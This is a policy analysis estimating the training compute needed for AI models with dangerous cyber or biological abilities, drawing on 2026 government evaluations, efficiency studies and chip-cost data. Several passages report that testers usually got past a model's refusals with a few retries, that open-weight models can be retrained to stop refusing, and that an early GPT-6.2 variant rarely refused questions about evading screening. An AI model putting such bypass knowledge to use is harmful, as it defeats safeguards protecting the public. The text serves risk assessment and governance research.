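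Moonshot AI's next large model came out in July 2026, and *Kimi K3* lists its active parameters as 104 billion. If Moonshot trained it on 16 to 32 trillion tokens, roughly the range of K2 and V4 Pro, training took between 1e25 and 2e25 FLOP. Reaching 1e26 would have taken 160 trillion tokens, about five times as many as DeepSeek reported for V4 Pro.

Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote in early December that people often overestimate how much computation the company's models need. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each used less than 1e26 FLOP, and many used far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

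On LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes reinforcement learning and called it bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Such agreements assume that inspectors will watch every group of chips large enough to matter. If frontier models need this little compute, unwatched hardware may soon be enough to train one, or may be already. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" leaves room for exceptions. He said that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 1e26, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too, but he thought several slightly older Opus models used less.

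| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1e25 | Hardware and training time |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 3.8e25 | Parameters and tokens |
| Grok 3 | 2025 | 4.6e26 | Hardware and training time |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2025 | 1.5e26 | Speculative; probably between 5e25 and 2e26 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 3e24 | Parameters and tokens |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2026 | 9.4e24 | Parameters and tokens |
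| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 1e25 to 2e25 | Parameters and an assumed token count |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | 2026 | Below 1e26 | Anthropic's statement |

xAI's Grok 4, which came out in 2025, is larger than anything in the table, at about 5e26 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* treats it as the largest run known at the time. So Anthropic released most of its 2026 models on less than a fifth of what xAI had spent on a single model a year earlier. On that count, those models also fall below California's line, although the law exists to cover frontier models.

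Training compute was already an unreliable guide to a model's capability in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.4e25 FLOP to train GPT-4.5, nearly twice its estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Yet Epoch analyst Josh You believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than an updated version of that Claude model, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* OpenAI did not scale up GPT-5 as it had earlier versions. Doing so would have taken about 1e27 FLOP for the initial training.

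### Hacking ability near the EU line

Among the dangers of AI, governments have published the most useful tests for cyberattacks. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 machines and an attack path of 32 steps. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack. The model being tested starts with access to the network and must carry out the remaining steps alone, using up to 100 million tokens.

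AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran Kimi K3 on this network ten times in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that K3 completed an average of 17 steps, against 28.5 for the most capable American models. In one attempt K3 finished the whole attack. AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended business systems by itself, if someone directed it and got it into the network first. The simulated network is easier to attack than a real one because it has no defenders and nothing happens when the model triggers an alarm.

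K3 did worse at writing attack code for 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. None of its attacks could run arbitrary code, the most serious outcome. The best American models achieved this for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro, the October model, as K3 with "substantially larger post-training compute", mostly reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that, on three new simulated networks with stronger security, it performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which represented the frontier of closed models in June. Neither model completed the hardest network.

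K3.1 Pro is the best available evidence on how much compute a model needs for serious hacking ability. Its original training probably took 1e25 to 2e25 FLOP. The total would reach 1e26 only if Moonshot used at least four times as much again on further training. That is possible, but it would be a very large amount of post-training for a company short of chips. The model therefore probably falls below a threshold of 1e26 FLOP but above the EU's threshold of 1e25.

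DeepSeek V4 Pro, which falls just under the EU's computing threshold, is weaker. CAISI tested it in five fields and found it about as capable overall as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. On CAISI's difficult hacking puzzles, it scored an estimated 32 percent, against 71 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. An attacker might still find it useful, especially given its low price.

### Biological weapons and general-purpose models

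The evidence on biology is harder to interpret. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help someone with a basic technical education to make a weapon of mass destruction. If the speculative estimate of Opus 4's training compute is right, a leading developer first reported that level of concern about a model trained with around 1e26 FLOP. Newer Claude models are more capable, and most were trained with less than that.

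That August, before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI tested how dangerous a malicious user could make it. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that OpenAI's researchers trained gpt-oss on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. The resulting model still fell short of o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, which was itself below the level that OpenAI classed as "High" risk for biology.

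Closed models have since improved a great deal. The biosecurity group SecureBio tested OpenAI's newest flagship with its biological safeguards removed (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). It found the model highly capable, but saw no clear jump over earlier ones. An early variant with only some of the safeguards switched off rarely refused requests about evading screening. OpenAI was able to fix this before release because it controls the only copies of the model.

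Benchmarks like these measure knowledge and problem-solving, but making a weapon also takes materials and laboratory skill, so a high score doesn't show that a novice could make one. OpenAI doesn't publish the training compute for its newest models, so SecureBio's results can't be placed on the same compute scale as K3.1 Pro's.

### Specialized biology models

Some models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of text. They can predict how a mutation will affect a protein or propose a new sequence with a desired property. They take far less compute to train than chatbots. Epoch AI searched for biology models trained with more than 1e25 FLOP and found none.

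Two of the largest, however, are well above the threshold of 1e23 FLOP in Biden's order. ESM3, a protein model that the company EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024, took about 1e24 FLOP. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. The formula gives 6 × 4e10 × 9.3e12, or about 2.2e24 FLOP. Roughly 725 H100s could do that in 90 days, and roughly 32 could reach the order's threshold in the same time.

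Export controls can do little about training runs that small, since a university or a modest company could rent the chips. But these models are less useful to an amateur. They don't explain laboratory work in plain language, and the user has to know what to ask for and how to make and test the result, so the danger comes mainly from skilled teams. The training data may be easier to control than the chips. Evo 2's developers, for example, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms.

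### Why train from scratch at all?

Someone who wants a dangerous model can download a strong one without paying to train it. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the closed ones, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. By December the gap was about the same, but open models had become much more capable. If the pattern continues, an open-weight model will match each new closed one after about half a year.

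Training an existing model further costs much less than training it from scratch. DeepSeek spent less than $300,000 turning an existing model into R1, its reasoning model of early 2025, according to heise's *AI Model DeepSeek v4*. DeepSeek had put the cost of training the underlying model at about $5.6 million, so the extra step cost around 5 percent as much. The draft treaty limits further training to 1e23 FLOP, about 1 percent of the computing power used in V4 Pro's original training run.

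Using the models can be cheap too. AISI estimated that an attempt at a simulated network attack that used all 100 million tokens cost about $46 with the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. The same attempt cost $85 with the Claude models AISI used for comparison. Safeguards barely slowed the testers down. V4 Pro sometimes refused a task, but the testers usually got past the refusal in a few more tries. Anyone who has a model's parameters can often train it to stop refusing.

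Moonshot tried a more durable precaution with K3.1 Pro by removing cyber-related material from the training data. The model scored 81.0 percent on Moonshot's own hacking test, against 90.5 percent for a similar version without the precautions, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The precautions lowered its score by about a tenth, but it still beat its predecessor. A determined user could try to teach it the missing material.

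The hardware needed to run the model is a bigger obstacle. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters in total, which take up 1.4 terabytes at four bits each. Just holding them takes 18 H100s, slightly more than the draft treaty would let anyone keep outside a monitored facility. Slower memory can hold part of the model, but then it runs much more slowly. These requirements put K3 out of reach of most hobbyists, but not of a criminal group that can afford to rent servers.

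Defenders of the controls reply that companies with large clusters produced these models, not volunteers with gaming PCs. At 40 percent utilization, V4 Pro's run would have occupied about 3,000 H100s for 90 days, and K3's up to 6,500. A final run also excludes the experiments that come before it, so Epoch AI compared final runs with total spending on research computing at OpenAI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. By this argument, a government that limits a developer's access to chips also delays the next model that everyone else can download.

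That is true, but the numbers of chips are small for a company. V4 Pro's 3,000 chips would be 3 percent of the H200 allowance that ByteDance and Tencent each reportedly had. Controls also can't recall models that have already been published. An attacker today would do far better to download K3.1 Pro than to train any model they could manage themselves, whether on old chips or on a thousand gaming PCs.

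This could change if strong open-weight models became scarce. Moonshot says it doesn't want to release open models that push the limits of hacking ability, and in October China proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools. Kryś and colleagues point out that scattered training would matter more if companies stopped publishing their models. Someone who wanted a model without restrictions would then have to build on an aging one or train a new one.

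### What would settle the number

The most useful test would compare models trained with the same methods but different amounts of compute, say from 1e23 to 1e26 FLOP. Testers would remove each model's safeguards and give it the kind of worst-case further training that OpenAI gave gpt-oss. They would then run all the models on the same simulated networks, and measure whether novices using them did better at harmless laboratory tasks than novices with only a search engine. Developers would also have to publish the full compute for each model, including reinforcement learning and synthetic data. Many of these models probably exist already, because large developers often train smaller versions before a big run. The least compute used to train a model that gave real help would show how much a dangerous model takes, at least for developers using that year's methods.

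## How fast better methods lower the amount needed

Any estimate of the compute needed to train a dangerous model goes out of date, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less. These reductions are called gains in algorithmic efficiency, though they come from better training data as well as better algorithms. If efficiency triples in a year, a model that took 9e24 FLOP to train at the start of the year takes 3e24 at the end. MIRI's draft treaty assumes that rate. Published estimates range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year, largely because researchers have measured different things.

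### Measuring progress from old models

Nobody trained a model with 2014's methods and 2023's computing power, so researchers have to compare models that differ in both. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compares the loss of 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard collections of text. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token.

They started from a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from the number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D):

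**loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β**

E is the error that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to the data. Ho and colleagues then added the date. They assumed that each year of progress has the same effect as multiplying N and D by fixed amounts, and called the results "effective" parameters and data. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so the doubling times (T) combine like this:

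**1 / T(compute) = 1 / T(parameters) + 1 / T(data)**

If effective parameters doubled every 14 months, for example, and effective data every 21 months, effective compute would double every 8.4 months.

Their central estimate for real models was also 8.4 months, which means the compute needed for a given loss fell about 2.7-fold a year. People usually round this to threefold. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 4.5 to 14.3 months, or from 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science written for governments, still relies on a 2024 study for its range of two- to sixfold a year.

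Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000-fold, but Ho and colleagues warned against taking this figure literally. They found no gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data. They also said they had no compelling evidence that modern methods would let an extremely small model match a much larger one.

Anson Ho later reviewed this and other estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He called one of his own assumptions, that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, "clearly false". The developers with the best methods may also have the most chips, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, argued that correcting for this could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times slower.

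### Why newer estimates are higher

Ho and colleagues looked only at pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, but much recent progress has come from later stages, such as reinforcement learning. Ho's best guess is now that the compute needed falls about tenfold a year when all of training is counted. He gives an 80 percent chance that the rate is between twofold and 50-fold, and doesn't put much trust in any single number. One of his checks compares OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020 with its much newer gpt-oss-20b, which took about the same compute to train but scored far higher on a broad knowledge test. The comparison suggests a rate of two- to fivefold a year.

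Aaron Scher, who led the writing of the draft treaty, estimated how quickly the compute needed to match a given ability falls once some model has reached it. He calls this "catch-up" progress, and it is closer to what governments need to know. In *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* (2025), he measured ability with a score that averages ten benchmarks. For each level of the score, he drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and nearly 60-fold a year on a weighted average of the lines.

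Scher expected the compute needed to fall about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80 percent range from twofold to 200-fold. He now considers the threefold rate too low for catch-up, because it covers only pre-training. At 20-fold a year, the treaty's limit of 16 H100s would have to drop below one H100 within a year.

But his method is fragile. The individual lines fell at rates from twofold to about 30,000-fold a year, and some rested on only two or three models. A critic in the comments saw this spread as a sign that the method was unreliable. The critic added that developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks, and that reasoning models do more of their computing when they answer questions, which isn't counted in training compute. But the critic agreed that threefold was too low for catch-up.

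A larger dataset also shows fast progress below the frontier. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analyzes 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Among major developers, the smallest amount of training compute that could reach a score of 15 percent on a difficult knowledge test, after correcting for guessing, fell 50-fold in at most 26 months, or at least sixfold a year. With small developers included, it fell almost 8,000-fold.

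Fifteen percent is a low score, so this is weak evidence about the abilities that governments fear. Mertens and colleagues found that, after allowing for compute and release date, every major developer got more out of its chips than the typical small one did. DeepSeek's advantage was 2.3-fold and Microsoft's was about 60-fold. They attributed 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier to the amount of compute.

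### Gains that depend on scale

Compute budgets grew while methods improved, and some methods save a larger share of the compute in bigger runs. When developers scale up such a method, efficiency seems to rise each year even if nobody has invented anything new.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this experimentally in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They compared methods by "compute-equivalent gain". If the old method needs compute C, the new one matches its performance with C / f(C), where f(C) is the gain. Most earlier estimates treat f as a constant, but Gundlach and colleagues let it vary with the size of the training run.

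The researchers first removed improvements from a small model one at a time. Most had reduced the computing needed by less than twofold. Multiplying the separate savings gave a 21.7-fold reduction compared with an older design, but the measured reduction was 7.9-fold because the improvements overlap.

Then they trained models of several sizes and found two changes whose benefits grow with scale. One was the switch from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, to the Transformer, which today's language models use. The Transformer needed about 8 times less compute than an LSTM to reach an easy performance target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. The other change was a better balance between model size and data. Developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained on.

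Gundlach and colleagues extended these results to about 1.3e22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. At that budget, the Transformer accounted for a 352-fold gain, the better balance for 3.7-fold, and everything else for 2.6-fold. These multiply to a total gain of about 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. At 1e16 FLOP, the total might be only 20-fold, or about 1.3-fold a year.

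The extrapolation is long. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the LSTM runs used less than 1e17 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues also didn't test data improvements or anything newer than 2023.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested data as well as recipes for building models. They took one published recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on different combinations of them with up to 1e19 FLOP. Over the whole period, better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better recipes improved it 3.7-fold. The newest recipe and dataset together improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold in six years.

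This is the best direct evidence for a slow rate, but Patel and Han give several reasons why their estimate may be too low. Some improvements help only in larger runs, and they tested neither synthetic data nor reinforcement learning. They also judged the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. For large models, however, the estimate could be too high, because they have room to learn from mediocre text and so may gain less from better data.

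These experiments are much smaller than what counts as small in policy. A run of 1e19 FLOP is a ten-thousandth of 1e23, the lowest threshold in President Biden's order. Anyone able to train at 1e23 today already has more compute than the 2023 budget in Gundlach's calculation, and can already use the Transformer. The experiments therefore don't show that a university or a volunteer network would gain only 1.3- or 1.6-fold a year, but they do suggest that someone whose budget stays fixed will gain less than the headline rate, because part of that rate came from growing budgets.

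Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that a cap on the size of training runs would stay effective longer than the draft treaty assumes, and that the case for banning research would be weaker. It uses an earlier version of Gundlach's figures, in which efficiency doubled about every 7 months (3.3-fold a year) as budgets grew, but would have doubled only every 13 months (1.9-fold a year) with compute held at 1e18 FLOP. The conclusion depends on future improvements resembling past ones. Ho points out that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does.

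### Cheaper to use does not mean cheaper to train

The price of using AI has fallen even faster than most estimates for training. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks fell 13-fold a year. The rate was 75-fold a year when a model had just reached a score, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

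Prices also fall because chips get cheaper and companies compete, so this price drop doesn't measure a fall in training compute. A developer can even use more training compute to make a model cheaper to run, by training a smaller model on much more text. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that cutting the compute for each answer tenfold takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. The same paper estimates that better algorithms alone lower prices about 3.2-fold a year for open-weight models on the science test (90 percent confidence interval: 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold).

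The estimated rate also depends on the test used. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of math problems and 3.2-fold a year on another.

Using the price trend to estimate training compute leads to large errors. If the compute needed fell 13-fold a year, an ability that took 1e25 FLOP to train would seem to need only 4.6e21 FLOP after three years. If it fell threefold a year, the ability would still need about 3.7e23 FLOP, 80 times as much.

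### A worked example

Suppose that training a model with a dangerous ability today takes 1e25 FLOP, the EU's threshold. The table shows how much compute the training would take later if better methods lowered that amount at each of three rates, and how many H100s could do it in 90 days at 40 percent utilization.

| Time from now | Slow: 1.57-fold a year, as Patel and Han measured | Middle: threefold a year, close to Ho and colleagues | Fast: 20-fold a year, as Scher expected |
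|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 1e25 FLOP; 3,250 H100s | 1e25 FLOP; 3,250 H100s | 1e25 FLOP; 3,250 H100s |
| One year | 6.4e24 FLOP; 2,070 H100s | 3.3e24 FLOP; 1,080 H100s | 5e23 FLOP; 160 H100s |
| Two years | 4.1e24 FLOP; 1,320 H100s | 1.1e24 FLOP; 360 H100s | 2.5e22 FLOP; 8 H100s |
| Three years | 2.6e24 FLOP; 840 H100s | 3.7e23 FLOP; 120 H100s | 1.3e21 FLOP; less than one H100 |

The compute needed to train a model with this ability would fall below the draft treaty's threshold of 1e24 FLOP in about five years at the slow rate, two years at the middle rate and nine months at the fast rate. It would take about 12 years at the slow rate, five at the middle rate and less than two at the fast rate before the 16 H100s that the treaty would leave unmonitored could do the training in 90 days.

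The last figure in the fast column is hard to believe because it assumes an 8,000-fold improvement in three years, and Scher's forecast covered only one year. For someone training from scratch, threefold a year seems a reasonable planning assumption, though it could easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. The rate could be much faster for someone who can learn from a stronger model.

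### Who gets there first

Better methods also help the companies that already lead. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of greater efficiency. The "access effect" makes a given ability cheaper to train, so more people can afford it. The "performance effect" lets a given budget buy more ability. Efficiency here includes cheaper chips as well as better methods.

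In one paper's example, a large developer, a medium-sized company and an individual each have a fixed budget. At first, none of them can train a model with a particular new ability. As training becomes more efficient, the large developer can do it first, then the company, and finally the individual. By then, the large developer can train much more capable models. Most new dangers should therefore appear first at a few large companies, where governments can look for them.

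If everyone has the same methods, the length of the wait is easy to calculate:

**delay in years = log(leader's compute / follower's compute) / log(yearly efficiency gain)**

If better methods cut the compute needed threefold each year, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute would reach the same capability about four years after the leader. The delay would be ten years at the slow rate in the table and 18 months at the fast one.

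The argument is about who is likely to reach dangerous abilities first, and those who reach them later could still do harm. Pilz and colleagues expect these abilities to spread, and say the delay is useful only if developers and governments use it to prepare. A company with a better model can find flaws in software and fix them before attackers with weaker models exploit them. This may not work in biology, where even a very good protein model might not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a slightly worse one.

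The leader's advantage also shrinks as performance on a task nears its limit. Programs have recognized handwritten digits with more than 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better one adds little. Likewise, once an attacker's model knows enough to help make a particular weapon, defenders may get little extra protection from having a model that knows more.

Someone else may discover a dangerous ability in a leading developer's model after release, before the developer itself notices it. Specialized models can be dangerous at a much smaller scale. Pilz and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, which took only about 1e20 FLOP to train. They also note that a leader can remove the delay by publishing its model's parameters. Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by about half a year, far less than any of the delays above.

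Leading developers can also lengthen the delay by keeping their methods secret. By 2023, the largest companies had become reluctant to publish details of how they trained their models. New methods then spread mainly when employees changed jobs, someone leaked them, or another team discovered them independently.

### What could speed up the followers

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model, the "student", on the outputs of a larger one, the "teacher". An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of its teacher's abilities with 3 percent of the training compute. Ordinary progress in methods, at threefold a year, would take about three years to achieve that reduction of more than 30-fold.

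But the 3 percent leaves out the compute already used to train the teacher model. Measurements of catch-up progress usually leave it out too, which is one reason they are so high. Distillation helps a follower approach the leader, but it doesn't explain how anyone first reached the new ability. If governments stopped the training of stronger models, followers would soon have learned what they could from the existing ones.

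For now, open-weight models can serve as teachers for distillation. Since people can also use these models directly, distillation matters most to someone who can't run a large one. A distilled version of Kimi K3 with some of the same abilities could need far fewer H100s than the 18 the original needs.

The effect of AI-assisted research is less clear. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates the case for thinking that it would mainly help the leaders. In a deliberately extreme model, ability depends on the quality of algorithms (A) and training compute (T):

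**ability = min(A, T) × T**

Here "min" means the smaller of the two. Suppose AI researchers raise the quality of algorithms from 1 to 10. The ability of a developer with 100 units of compute rises from 100 to 1,000. A developer with one unit stays at 1, because it doesn't have enough compute to use the better algorithms.

Better data could help small developers more, since it accounted for most of the gains that Patel and Han measured in very small training runs. They also report that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, suggested automated researchers could find such improvements by training models on different data and comparing the results. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that data shortages would slow the acceleration of AI research but probably not stop it.

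The largest developers have the best models for doing research and the most chips for running experiments, so AI-assisted research will probably increase their lead at first. Other developers would benefit later, as the methods leaked or as they gained access to similar models.

### Measuring the rate for small developers

The most useful next step would be to repeat Patel and Han's experiment on a larger scale. Their full grid combined seven recipes with seven datasets, for 49 training runs. At 1e22 FLOP per run, the grid would take about 160 H100s for 90 days, which a government institute could afford. Smaller grids at 1e20 and 1e21 FLOP per run would show whether the yearly gain rises with the size of the run. Researchers could then estimate the rate at 1e23 or 1e24 FLOP without extrapolating across five powers of ten.

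Researchers would need to run the experiment both with and without a teacher model, and count the teacher's compute separately. They would also need to include reinforcement learning and test the models on tasks such as simulated network attacks, which are closer to the feared abilities than multiple-choice questions are.

An easier test is already possible. In September 2025, DeepSeek released a model that scored about 65 on the index Scher used, after roughly 3.8e24 FLOP of training. The critic in the comments predicted that within a year, some developer would reach that score with about 3e23 FLOP, a 13-fold reduction. That year has passed, so anyone with good compute estimates for the models released in that time can check the prediction. They should also record whether the developer was small and had a stronger model to learn from.

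## What the same training costs on older chips

A developer without the newest chips can use a larger number of older ones, but they take more electricity and are harder to run together. A training run at the EU's threshold of 1e25 FLOP would need about eight times as many of Nvidia's 2017 data center chips as H100s, and 3.4 times the electricity. A government could easily afford that, but the same ratios would be much harder to manage on a run 50 times larger.

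### What a newer process node buys

Transistors on a newer node are smaller, use less energy and switch faster. *Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, gives standard estimates relative to 12 nm. A wafer is the disc of silicon on which a factory makes many chips at once.

| Relative to 12 nm | 16 nm | 12 nm | 7 nm | 5 nm | 3 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of the same circuit | 1.16 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
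| Power | 1.29 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Delay | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Price of a wafer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.69 | 2.11 | 2.62 |
| Cost per transistor | 1.16 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

At 5 nm, a circuit takes up about a fifth of the area it needs at 12 nm and uses less than half the power. The step from 5 nm to 3 nm saves space but hardly any power or money. Analysts disagree about whether the cost per transistor is still falling. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make*, it stopped falling about a decade ago, at 28 nm. *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, says it still falls at 5 nm and 3 nm for customers that order wafers in large volumes.

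Faster transistors speed up training only while the chip is doing arithmetic. For part of the time it is waiting for data from memory, and chipmakers can attach the same fast memory to an old processor as to a new one. *Defying Moore* estimates the overall gain with this formula:

**speedup = 1 / (memory share / memory speedup + arithmetic share / arithmetic speedup + latency share / latency speedup)**

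For language models, the article assumes that arithmetic takes 64 percent of the time, memory 26 percent, and latency 10 percent, where latency is time spent on small operations that are too short to keep the chip busy. Moving from 12 nm to 3 nm makes the arithmetic 14.5 times faster and the small operations perhaps 2.6 times faster, but the memory gets no faster. The overall speedup is 1 / (0.26 + 0.64/14.5 + 0.10/2.6), or about 2.9. From 7 nm to 3 nm, it is only 1.45.

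These shares come from BERT, a small language model from 2018, running on a single chip. Today's large models probably spend more of their time on arithmetic, so a new node would help them more. The formula predicted that an A100 would train BERT 2.3 times as fast as a V100, which is reasonably close to the measured figure of 2.1. The A100's peak speed is 2.5 times the V100's, so the V100 did slightly better than its specifications suggest.

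### What design buys

Nvidia's P100 of 2016, made at 16 nm, peaked at about 21 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. A year later, the V100 reached 125 trillion at the same 300 watts. The V100's 12 nm process was only a refinement of the 16 nm one, so nearly all of this sixfold gain came from design. Nvidia had added matrix units, which multiply blocks of numbers at once. Training a language model consists mostly of such multiplications.

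Chips also run faster with shorter numbers, which need smaller circuits and less data movement. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* found that going from 32-bit arithmetic to 16-bit arithmetic on matrix units made chips about ten times faster. The H100 can double its speed again by using 8-bit numbers, which the V100's matrix units don't support.

Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), which went into its data centers in 2015, showed what a suitable design could do at 28 nm. It had a grid of 65,536 multipliers that passed numbers directly to their neighbors instead of fetching them from memory each time. It peaked at 92 trillion operations a second on 8-bit whole numbers and drew at most 75 watts. Nvidia's M40, from the same year and also made at 28 nm, reached 7 trillion 32-bit operations a second with 250 watts.

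That TPU could run finished models but not train them. Training needs decimal numbers, which can represent very small adjustments, and much faster memory than the ordinary kind it had. On 16-bit whole numbers, the TPU ran at a quarter of its top speed, about 23 trillion operations a second. Per watt, that is still nearly three-quarters of what the V100 achieved on 16-bit decimals two years later.

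The H100 does 3.4 times as much arithmetic per watt as the V100. Based on the node estimates, the newer manufacturing process would account for a factor of about 2.3, which leaves about 1.5 for design. Someone limited to an old node can copy the design improvements.

*Defying Moore* argues that a better design could make up the whole difference. It describes Galileo, a 12 nm chip that exists only in simulation, which drops circuits that AI doesn't need and moves data more efficiently. The larger version peaks at 590 trillion operations a second and 350 watts. In simulation, it trained models about 1.1 times as fast as the 350-watt H100 across a set of standard AI tasks, but it was slower at training BERT, the task closest to a modern chatbot, and it has less than half of the H100's memory. No company has written the software that thousands of these chips would need to work together. The simulation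 is a good reason not to treat the V100 as the best possible 12 nm chip, but it doesn't show that a 12 nm chip can match an H100 in a large training run.

### What an older chip costs to make and run

In 2020, Saif Khan and Alexander Mann compared chip costs by node for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. CSET's *AI chips* concludes that using older AI chips makes training at least ten times as costly and slow overall, mainly because of electricity. Manufacturing costs differ much less. CSET's *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs $17,000* gives their estimates of what a customer would pay the factory for a large AI chip:

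| | 16/12 nm | 10 nm | 7 nm | 5 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per wafer | $3,984 | $5,992 | $9,346 | $16,988 |
| Price per chip | $331 | $274 | $233 | $238 |

Judging by the prices, a 5 nm wafer produces about 71 chips and a 16/12 nm wafer only 12, because the same circuitry takes up about six times the area on the older wafer. The older wafer is so much cheaper that each of its chips costs only 39 percent more. These prices come from a model, and the industry site SemiWiki found that the model's capital costs differed more from its own estimates at each newer node.

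Buyers pay far more than this for a finished AI chip. Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 in 2025 at about $26,000, which also covers memory, packaging, design and Nvidia's profit. Epoch found that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49 percent more performance each year from 2023 to 2025. A dollar spent on A100s in 2023 bought about 0.64 times as much performance as a dollar spent on H100s in 2025. The figure was 2.3 times for the GB300, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and 0.32 times for the slowed-down H20.

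The H100 does 17 times as much computation per dollar as the P100 of 2016, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, and the GB300 does about 37 times as much. But part of a chip's price is the seller's profit. Google's TPU v6e delivered nearly six times as much performance per dollar as the H100 when Epoch priced it at what Google pays its suppliers. A state that makes its own chips can also avoid Nvidia's margin, which offsets some of the cost of an older node.

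Energy efficiency has improved more slowly. Rahman, in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, puts the H100 at up to 1.4 trillion operations a second per watt. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI estimated that efficiency doubled every three years, or rose about 26 percent a year. Between the V100 and the H100, which came out about five years apart, it rose 28 percent a year.

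### The same run on different chips

Suppose a developer wants to finish a run of 1e25 FLOP in 180 days at 30 percent utilization. There are about 1.56e7 seconds in 180 days, so the chips need a combined peak speed of:

**1e25 / (0.30 × 1.56e7) = 2.14e18 FLOP/s**

Dividing this by each chip's peak gives the number of chips. The power figures use Nvidia's maximum ratings and cover the chips alone.

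| Chip | Node | Peak (trillion FLOP/s) | Watts | For 1e25 FLOP | For 5e26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 5 nm class | 989 | 700 | 2,200 chips; 1.5 MW | 108,000 chips; 76 MW |
| A100 | 7 nm | 312 | 400 | 6,900 chips; 2.7 MW | 343,000 chips; 137 MW |
| V100 | 12 nm | 125 | 300 | 17,000 chips; 5.1 MW | 857,000 chips; 257 MW |
| M40 | 28 nm | 7 | 250 | 306,000 chips; 77 MW | 15 million chips; 3,800 MW |

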